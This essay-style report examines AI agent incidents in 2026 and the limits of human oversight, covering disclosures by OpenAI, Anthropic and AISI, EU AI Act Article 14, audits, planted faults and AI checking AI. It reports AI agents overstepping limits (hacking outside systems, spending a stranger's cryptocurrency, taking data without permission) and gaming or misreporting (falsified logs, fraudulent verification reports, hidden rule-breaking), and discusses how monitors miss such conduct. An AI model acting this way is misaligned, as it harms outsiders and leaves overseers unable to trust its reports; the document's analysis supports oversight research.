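In most of the 2026 cases, developers and testers took much longer to detect a problem than to disclose it. They noticed quickly when the effects were obvious, as with GPT-4o, or when a monitor happened to catch something, as at AISI. They took months when the problem harmed outsiders who had not noticed it either.

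Later disclosures fit this pattern. In October OpenAI published four more cases from June. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), which relies partly on Fortune, reports that OpenAI did not discover three of them until August or September. In one, a model used a stranger's cryptocurrency to pay for something it needed. In another, a model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website without permission, and a second model meant to check its work did not consistently flag this. OpenAI's public list then contained 19 incidents, most from May or June.

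Outsiders sometimes find the evidence first. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Transluce, a research laboratory, told the Canadian government in late September about apparent attempts in May and June to hack the website of its national archives. Transluce thought the attempts resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute them. According to the same timeline, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. The site had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the police.

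### Is this how reliable organisations behave?

One can read this record as a sign of health. High-reliability organisations report mistakes and study near misses, whereas the nuclear commands that Sagan studied hid or explained away theirs. OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack a day after discovering it. Anthropic searched for incidents that no victim had reported, and after finding the fourth incident it extended the search to about 481 million records. AISI acknowledged that its own choices had helped cause the problem. None of the three organisations blamed an individual in its account, although each had an obvious candidate, such as OpenAI's on-call staff.

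They also stopped or delayed work that was valuable to them. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack, along with models derived from it. Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. Some of those environments were still awaiting human review at the end of August. In late September OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour, even though the model had performed impressively. By contrast, it had gone ahead with GPT-4o because of good results, despite testers' doubts.

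That decision is the best evidence that a developer has learned something, since it cost OpenAI sales. But it is only one decision, made while reporters and governments were watching closely, and it doesn't show what the company would do if a competitor were about to overtake it. Sagan's test was whether an organisation stops repeating its mistakes. OpenAI's list includes an incident from 6 October, when a model meant to verify results tried to submit fraudulent reports about them. OpenAI listed the incident soon afterwards, so it may be getting better at noticing misbehaviour before it gets better at preventing it.

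The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was unusually open for the industry, but narrow. Wijk and colleagues (two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation) spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. METR (2026) states that OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and that nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. Fortune (2026) also noted the limited period. The agreed questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies.

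These limits matter because the investigators did not examine the most revealing human decisions. Almost everything known about who saw the message board in May, or why the tests resumed in July, comes from OpenAI. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs, but the investigators could not settle this because they had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out.

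According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and should examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to this. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. But it still required the company's consent, whereas the NTSB decided for itself which questions to ask about the crash in Tempe.

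### How often do such failures happen?

The disclosures do not include a failure rate. Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating that many incidents. In November California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings, according to *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026). That claim has not been tested in court. Even if it is accurate, the failure rate depends on the number of runs. Eighty failures would be one in 1,000 if there were 80,000 runs, but one in a million if there were 80 million.

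Two of the accounts give a number of runs. Anthropic's first search found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. These rates are not directly comparable, because AISI gave every agent internet access and counted less serious actions, while Anthropic counted only cases where a model got into a real organisation's systems. AISI's figures are more useful for comparing models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, although the runs were not fully independent, because some agents found instructions that earlier ones had left for them.

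The number of known incidents also depends on how well people search. Anthropic's wider search found its four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only 47 per cent of incidents would still have a 5 per cent chance of finding all four (0.47⁴). Anthropic also designed the search after studying those four cases, which made them easier to find.

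Failures in testing also don't show how often customers' versions fail. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were less than a hundredth as likely to attack systems outside the test when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Both companies say the safeguards in those products would also have blocked much of the behaviour. But developers run their newest and least understood models internally first, often without those safeguards, so customers' experience is a poor guide to the risk from internal use.

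Developers also decide what to look for, what counts as serious and when to publish. A company that searches hundreds of millions of records will report more incidents than one that searches none, so ranking developers by their published incidents would make the careful ones look worse. A fairer comparison would need the number of runs, the share of runs searched, and the share of deliberately planted incidents that the search found.

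## What does the law ask of human overseers, and can they deliver it?

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves how to tighten their checks after the incidents of 2026. In the European Union (EU), the AI Act will make human oversight compulsory for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and systems that keep products such as medical devices safe. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites the European Commission's estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

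The Act divides the work between a provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, who uses it. Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. The software company is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the recruiter is the overseer.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, has five paragraphs, which bind the provider. The first requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. Under the third, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the product or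 specify them for the deployer to carry out. For example, the ranking software might hide its scores until the recruiter has read an application, or its manual might tell employers to reread a sample of the rejected applications.

The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
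- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

An inspector could check in an afternoon whether the override and the stop button work. The other three abilities depend on what the recruiter knows and notices, which an inspector cannot check by examining the software.

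The fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because nurses who checked medicines together did no better than nurses who checked alone. But the rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, and those are the fields where a false match can do the most harm.

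The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. The employer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

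Neither article specifies how many applications a recruiter may review in an hour or what share of errors a recruiter should catch. The employer is free to organise its own staff. A recruiter with twenty seconds per application would be a poor safeguard, but a regulator could object only by arguing that "necessary support" includes time.

### Late dates and unfinished standards

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) postponed them days before the deadline. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules will apply to hiring software and other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus left Article 14 unchanged but weakened a more general duty to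 train staff. Companies now only have to support the development of AI literacy, rather than ensure "a sufficient level" of it, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The delay came partly from a lack of harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained when it proposed the Omnibus. These standards are technical documents that turn a law's general wording into specific requirements, and regulators presume that a provider who follows them complies with the law. A draft standard on human oversight now exists, published in Germany by the standards institute DIN as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It has clauses on testing for automation bias, overloaded overseers, the independence of people who review biometric matches, and situations where nobody could intervene in real time. Those are the right subjects, but the public could comment on the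 draft until 7 October 2026, so the requirements may still change. DIN also describes the draft as intended mainly for organisations that put systems on the market, so an employer looking for advice on staffing may find less in it.

In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guide to Article 14. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has a checklist for automated decisions that includes training exercises built on known failures (EDPS, 2026). These exercises are sensible, since seeing an aid fail made people more careful than a warning did. A checklist can confirm that the exercises took place. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts this kind of test, which takes few resources, with experiments on whether overseers reduce the risk, which take far more.

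### When has a person really decided?

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let people ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

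Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations are tempted to add somebody who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule this way in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and banks used the score to decide whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it, even though a bank employee had the final say. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an employer could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still break Article 22 if its recruiters follow the software's ranking of applicants so closely that the software in effect decides.

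Laux and Ruschemeier think it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision. A recruiter who agrees with 98 per cent of an AI system's rankings may have read every application or none of them. An outsider can likewise learn little from the high approval rate of someone who supervises a coding agent.

### Can a law require people to know their own bias?

Article 14 appears to be the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier found nothing in its history to explain why it names no other. People can also be biased against a good algorithm, for example, and a provider eager to prevent automation bias might encourage overseers to overrule sound advice.

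Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that Article 14 places the duty to address automation bias on the provider alone, because they think the deployer should share it. The bias depends partly on the software's design, which the provider controls, but also on workload, fatigue, training and whether anyone holds the overseer accountable, which the deployer controls. Article 26 does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that its references to competence and training should still cover it, which is plausible, though no court has confirmed that reading.

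The duty is also weak, since the provider only has to enable people to "remain aware" of the bias. A provider might think a warning in the manual is enough, although warnings had no significant effect on the students in Skitka's flight simulator. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the article also requires oversight to be effective, so an ineffective warning should not count as compliance.

A regulator who wanted to fine a provider would then have to prove that the bias had occurred, and one bad decision is weak evidence of that. The recruiter may have rejected a good applicant because the software ranked them low, or might have rejected them anyway. Suppose recruiters working alone judge 80 per cent of a certain kind of difficult application correctly, but only 60 per cent when the software gets them wrong. An experiment would need about 80 such applications judged with the software and 80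 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the software gets one application in 50 wrong, a recruiter would have to review about 4,000 ordinary applications to encounter 80 errors. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials and the time recorded for each decision.

People often can't agree on the right answer either. In an example from earlier work by Markus Langer and colleagues, a provider promises that its software will select every group at no less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most successful group. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the software fails the provider's test, but picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. If it had picked 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, chance could hardly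 explain the gap. Even then, missing the provider's threshold would not settle whether the selection was discriminatory, because EU courts decide that largely from context.

The duty in Article 14 does not apply if a provider declares that its system is not high-risk. The provider can do this if, among other conditions, the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". But automation bias may undermine that review. Laux and Ruschemeier want providers to consider the bias before they claim this exemption. They also want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

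They are persuasive about individual cases, but a regulator does not have to wait for one. It could require a provider or an employer to plant wrong rankings among real ones and report how many the recruiters correct. This would test the whole arrangement at a modest cost. The draft standard's clause on testing for automation bias could become the basis for such a requirement.

### Does a human overseer make a bad system look acceptable?

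In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and found little evidence that people could do what the policies expected. He argued that this makes the policies worse than useless, because an agency can keep using a faulty algorithm by telling critics that a person has the last word. When the algorithm does harm, both the agency and the company that sold it can blame that person.

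In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when sentencing. COMPAS is a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will offend again, and the company kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and said that the score must not determine the sentence. It relied on judges to give the score the right weight, without any evidence that the warnings would help them do so.

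Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then review this evidence and could block the adoption. Experiments published since 2022 mostly strengthen his case. In some of them, doctors and programmers missed errors made by AI systems. The weakness of his proposal is that it judges the algorithm more strictly than whatever it replaces. If caseworkers already make many bad decisions unaided, a long wait for proof also harms people. An agency could reduce that problem by comparing the new arrangement with the old one in a small trial, instead of having to meet an absolute standard.

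In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where critics blamed operators who had relied on a misleading light. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot with little practice at flying by hand at that height pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The pilots made errors, but the automation had put them in the position Bainbridge warned about.

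The crash in Tempe partly fits this account, because prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber. It fits less well than Flight 447, because she could have watched the road but chose to watch television. Elish's argument gives investigators a reason to ask how much control an operator had before deciding how much blame to assign, but it doesn't excuse every operator.

### What people add besides catching errors

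Human oversight has other aims besides catching errors. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a seminar held in 2025, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg names risk reduction, human autonomy, accountability and trustworthy AI. She also counts reviewing a contested decision as a form of human involvement. She notes that the AI Act is narrower, since it covers only oversight that reduces risk while a system is running.

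Contesting a decision differs from monitoring because the applicant points out the error and supplies the evidence, so the recruiter doesn't have to notice it alone. For example, an applicant whom the software ranked low because of a two-year gap in employment can explain that she was caring for her father. Local knowledge can help in a similar way, as when a recruiter knows that a nearby factory closed that year and left many good workers with the same gap.

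This protection is valuable but patchy. Applicants can only contest decisions they know about, and many won't bother. If one wrongly rejected applicant in 20 complains, and the employer corrects 80 per cent of those decisions, 96 per cent of the wrong rejections still stand. Nobody complains about being wrongly accepted, so complaints don't stop dangerous approvals.

The arguments for human oversight from dignity and responsibility would apply even if the software never made a mistake. Many people think that somebody who refuses them a job or a loan owes them reasons and should be able to listen to their reply. A person can also apologise, change the policy or lose their position over a bad decision, and software cannot do any of these in a way that satisfies the person it harmed. Some applicants would no doubt prefer an accurate machine to a prejudiced recruiter. But a recruiter can give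 reasons and hear objections without ranking applicants better than the software does, so people's poor results in experiments on error detection do not refute these arguments.

They do limit what a government can claim for it. If a human reviewer is there to hear appeals, the law should give the reviewer time to listen and the power to change the outcome, and require some other way of keeping the software's error rate down. A recruiter who confirms every ranking doesn't catch the software's errors or give applicants a hearing.

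### Four conditions, and one recruiter

Langer and colleagues say that effective oversight depends on access to the relevant knowledge, power to change what happens, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. On their account, a recruiter would need all four to effectively oversee software that ranks 300 applicants a week and shows the recruiter the top 30.

| Condition | What the recruiter needs | What could undermine it |
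|---|---|---|
| Access to knowledge | The applications, the reasons for each rank, and results for different groups | The other 270 applications never appear on the screen |
| Power to act | Authority to interview somebody with a low rank | A manager must approve any departure from the ranking |
| Self-control | The time and energy to pay attention | The review comes at the end of a day of interviews |
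| Fitting intentions | A wish to find good applicants and treat them fairly | A bonus for filling posts quickly |

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that oversight may exist in name only if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. They do not estimate how often this happens, but nothing in the right-hand column of the table would be unusual in an ordinary office.

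The hidden applications are the worst problem here, because even a careful recruiter can't help applicants they never see. The employer could have the recruiter also read 20 applications a week, drawn at random from the other 270. If one in ten of those applicants deserved an interview, the sample would include about two of the 27, so most would still miss out. But within a few weeks the employer would know that the ranking was failing, and could demand a correction or stop using it.

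Langer and Sarah Sterz also argue, in the same report, that someone is an effective overseer if and only if they are morally responsible for the outcome and have fitting intentions. This explains why Elish's crumple zones are unfair: an organisation holds people responsible without giving them the knowledge or control that responsibility requires. The four conditions are less useful for predicting who will catch errors. A programmer who reads the code, has time to test it, wants it to work and still misses a silent defect seems to meet all four. One could say the programmer lacked access to the relevant knowledge, but if every failure counts as a lack of access, the conditions can never be wrong. They are more useful as a list of things to put right before work starts, and the employer would still need to test the result.

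### Giving the duty to institutions

The recruiter cannot tell from one week's list whether the software disadvantages women, but the employer or an auditor with a year of records can. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study the system's overall behaviour and redesign it, and compliance oversight, in which an official enforces the rules. Under the AI Act, the provider of hiring software assesses its own compliance before selling it, so no outsider has to confirm in advance that the oversight works.

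Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools to hire or promote people there to have had an independent bias audit within the previous year and to publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer can therefore skip the audit by saying that its recruiters make the real decisions. If those recruiters oversee the tool only in name, neither they nor an auditor is really checking it.

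Illinois also has an audit law, while the federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. This is better than giving the duty to a single reviewer, because directors can delay a product and auditors can examine records that no user sees. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, and the company can ignore such findings without breaking any law.

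## Which remedies make up for human weakness?

Audits and reviews prevent harm only if somebody notices what is wrong. The remedies that depend least on human attention take effect earlier, by removing the opportunity for an error or by letting people undo it.

### Making errors impossible, or easy to undo

An interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds. A microwave oven won't run with its door open, so nobody has to remember to shut it. Software engineers get the same effect by limiting permissions. An access token that cannot delete a database protects it just as well when the engineer is tired, and the protection doesn't weaken over time.

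Bar-code scanning in hospitals is close to an interlock. A nurse scans a patient's wristband and a drug, and a computer warns if they don't match. In 2010 Eric Poon and colleagues published observations of 14,041 doses at a Boston hospital. Leaving aside errors of timing, staff got 11.5 per cent of doses wrong on wards without scanning and 6.8 per cent on wards with it, and potentially harmful errors roughly halved. That is a larger reduction than a second nurse achieved on the Australian geriatric wards.

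People weaken such systems by working around them. Ross Koppel and colleagues found in 2008 that nurses attached copies of patients' bar codes to carts and door frames, and overrode the warnings for about 10 per cent of drugs. Often they had a practical reason, such as a bar code that wouldn't scan. An engineer whose AI agent keeps stopping because it lacks permission has a similar reason to give it a token with broader access.

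Staged release limits the damage from errors that nobody prevented. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, a new version fails on one in 10,000, and the company takes a day to withdraw it after noticing the fault. About 100 more requests fail during that day if everybody has the new version, but only about one fails if one user in 100 has it. With the smaller release, however, the company has to wait longer for evidence of the fault. At an average of one failure a day, it has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none on the first day and a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in three days. Staged release also does little against silent defects, because someone must recognise the failures.

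Undo gives people time to correct an error after they notice it. For example, a cloud provider could keep every deleted database for a week before destroying it. But undo cannot make a leaked file private again.

People design all these safeguards and can design them badly. But they design each one once, without a queue of requests waiting, and can test it by attempting the forbidden action on a copy of the system. This uses human attention much better than asking someone to watch for the same error every day.

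### Planting faults for reviewers to find

Permissions cannot determine whether a change to a billing program is correct, so somebody still has to judge it. Reviewers who rarely see faults will miss more of them. One remedy is to add faults deliberately, just as airports show fake weapons to baggage screeners. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the screeners then learn whether they spotted them.

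Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find the real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Each student searched 250 images, 25 of which contained a T, once with extra practice images and once without. For about half the students, the extra images were 50 planted Ts scattered through the task, with feedback after each, which raised the share of images containing a T from a tenth to a quarter. The other students saw 50 extra images in a single block midway through the task, and 25 of those contained a T.

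Both methods significantly increased the share of real targets that students found, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent in every condition. This is better than if the students had merely become more willing to report a target, which signal detection theory predicts would also have raised false alarms.

In later experiments, students who had to look for both Ts and Os improved mainly on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's attention to similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the image. A company that plants dangerous delete commands may therefore make its reviewers better at spotting delete commands but no better at noticing that a program ignores refunds.

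The method also takes more time when real targets are very rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives the incidence of breast cancer in Australia as about 115 per 100,000. For one scan in ten to show cancer, a clinic would have to add about 11 planted cases to every 100 real scans. The same study found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read each scan. A clinic that already pays for two readers may gain little from adding planted cases.

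Even if planted faults don't make anyone more alert, they measure what share of faults reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted faults, their true catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between 71 and 87 per cent. The company must remove every planted fault before the code goes live.

Becker and colleagues list several other ways of making people search carefully that failed to stop them missing rare targets, including a compulsory delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding points of friction, rotating staff and giving them regular practice at the underlying work. Older research on automation gives some support to rotation and practice, but the failure of the compulsory delay suggests that a pause by itself may only make careless approval slower.

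### Asking people to explain what they approved

Comprehension audits require more of people. Bodkin and colleagues proposed them in October 2026 for companies that use AI to do AI research. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and call in the people responsible at short notice. These people must explain the work without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis.

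At least one team member must thoroughly understand each important part of the design, the code and the process that produced it. The team need only be familiar with the results, and nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. If the team fails the audit, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. The auditors do not punish individuals, so people should be less inclined to hide what they don't know.

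The number of audits a company needs depends on how common poor understanding is. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If one in 20 would fail, 17 audits have only a 58 per cent chance, and the company would need 90 to reach 99 per cent. These figures assume that auditors always recognise poor understanding. If a quarter of projects deserve to fail but auditors recognise poor understanding only half the time, 17 audits have a 90 per cent chance of finding a failure.

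Bodkin and colleagues found a steep fall in human review comments per line of code in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent. Over roughly the same period, human comments per line fell to 36 per cent of their earlier level on changes written with AI, and to 46 per cent on other changes. This is about what would happen if people wrote as many comments as before but spread them over nearly three times as much code.

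No company has yet tried the audits, and the grading rules are untested. People might cram for them, or a developer might choose lenient auditors. People can also understand a program and still miss its faults, as programmers do when debugging their own work. The main advantage of an audit is that it examines a small sample properly. A team that expects one also has a reason to read what its agents produce, and in Skitka's experiment, holding people accountable for accuracy reduced automation bias.

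### Taking the operator away

Another remedy is to stop asking a person to watch. Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, so nobody has to stay alert for hours, as Uber's operator in Tempe had to.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries, set off airbags or were likely to have caused serious injuries. The largest reduction was at intersections, where they had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99). None of the eleven crash types studied was significantly more common.

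Independent researchers have since reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities, using crashes that people would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a 68 per cent lower crash rate for Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 such crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

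The Waymo figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 per cent. The results also varied by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

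The researchers had to judge which crashes a human driver would have reported, and kept only 22 per cent of the 736 incidents that companies had filed. Even if they had wrongly excluded half of Waymo's driverless crashes, the corrected rate would be 2.56 per million miles, still 37 per cent below the human rate.

Other limits of the comparison are harder to correct for. Waymo's cars mostly drove on slower streets, and the human average includes drivers who were drunk or half asleep, so the comparison does not show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. It also covers too few miles to reveal much about deaths, since at one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about half a death in 50 million. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company supplied its mileage, and it limits its conclusion to the vehicles it studied.

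Driverless cars still depend on people. Engineers write the software and decide where the cars may go. In May 2026, Waymo suspended its freeway service in several cities to fix the cars' behaviour around construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Waymo also employs remote staff who respond to requests from the cars.

In January 2026, one of these answers was wrong. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB found that the worker replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The software had already made mistakes of its own. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 after Texas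 officials counted at least 19 illegal passes. In the January case, though, the car had stopped correctly, and the human check led it to drive on.

This remedy suits driving unusually well because companies can limit where a car operates, crashes are obvious, and regulators can count them over tens of millions of miles. A company that removes the reviewer from an AI agent's irreversible decisions would usually have none of these advantages.

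### Using AI to check AI

An AI reviewer does not get bored and can read as fast as another AI writes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that criticises code. The model found more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who used the model found about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false bugs than it did.

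Some later results are also encouraging. Ratings from other models improved doctors' diagnoses in Qazi's 2026 trial, and AI helped the Swedish radiologists find more cancers. In both cases the AI pointed a qualified person to something they could examine.

Asking a different model should help, but less than one might hope, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. In a second set, of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

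More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. Using a checker from another company made only a small difference, since sharing a developer raised agreement by 2 to 7 percentage points after controlling for other factors.

Suppose one model answers questions and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A second model answers the same questions as a check and is wrong equally often, and a person investigates every disagreement. An error gets through only if both models give the same wrong answer.

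| Relationship between the models' errors | Chance the checker is wrong when the first model is | Chance they then agree | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with random wrong answers | 10% | 33% | 1 in 300 answers |
| Same wrong answers attract both | 10% | 60% | 1 in 167 |
| Same questions are also hard for both | 50% | 60% | 1 in 33 |

The 50 per cent in the last row is an illustrative figure, not a measured one. At that level, the checker still catches 70 per cent of the errors but misses nine times as many as an independent checker would.

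Adding more models does not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took a majority vote among 15 models, which was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. The comparison slightly favours the single model, because the researchers used the correct answers to pick it. Still, if the models had erred independently, a vote among 15 reasonably accurate ones would have been almost perfect. Multiple-choice questions may also make the models' errors look more correlated than they are, because question writers deliberately include tempting wrong answers.

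Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a grader overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A developer can avoid this by using a different kind of check, such as running a program and comparing its output with a known result.

### Can AI do the safety research itself?

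In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. The behaviours included deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round a model's safeguards. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them and checked their scores.

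Anthropic, where the work was done, reports that the agents' best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The methods also improved scores on tests the agents had never seen, and most of the benefit carried over to larger models.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten behaviours, and in all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one. But the people had a single attempt, whereas the agents could learn from their results and try again, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' score is also the best of about 150, which favours lucky results. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied only by chance, the best would be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average.

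Anthropic's summary for deception should be read with similar care. It compares the agents' 85 per cent with 20 per cent for people, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. The agents did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

The study is good evidence that AI can do useful safety work once people have defined the problem and a way to measure success. It is much weaker evidence that AI can replace those people. The researchers chose the behaviours and the tests, and their choice mattered because when agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Tests also miss problems that nobody thought to measure. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not detect the recklessness behind its models' break-ins.

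A monitor also found cheating in 39 of about 1,600 runs. For example, some agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and others hid that they had broken a rule. The monitor was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. Developers report that monitoring a model's written reasoning has limits.

### Who decides that the checker is good enough?

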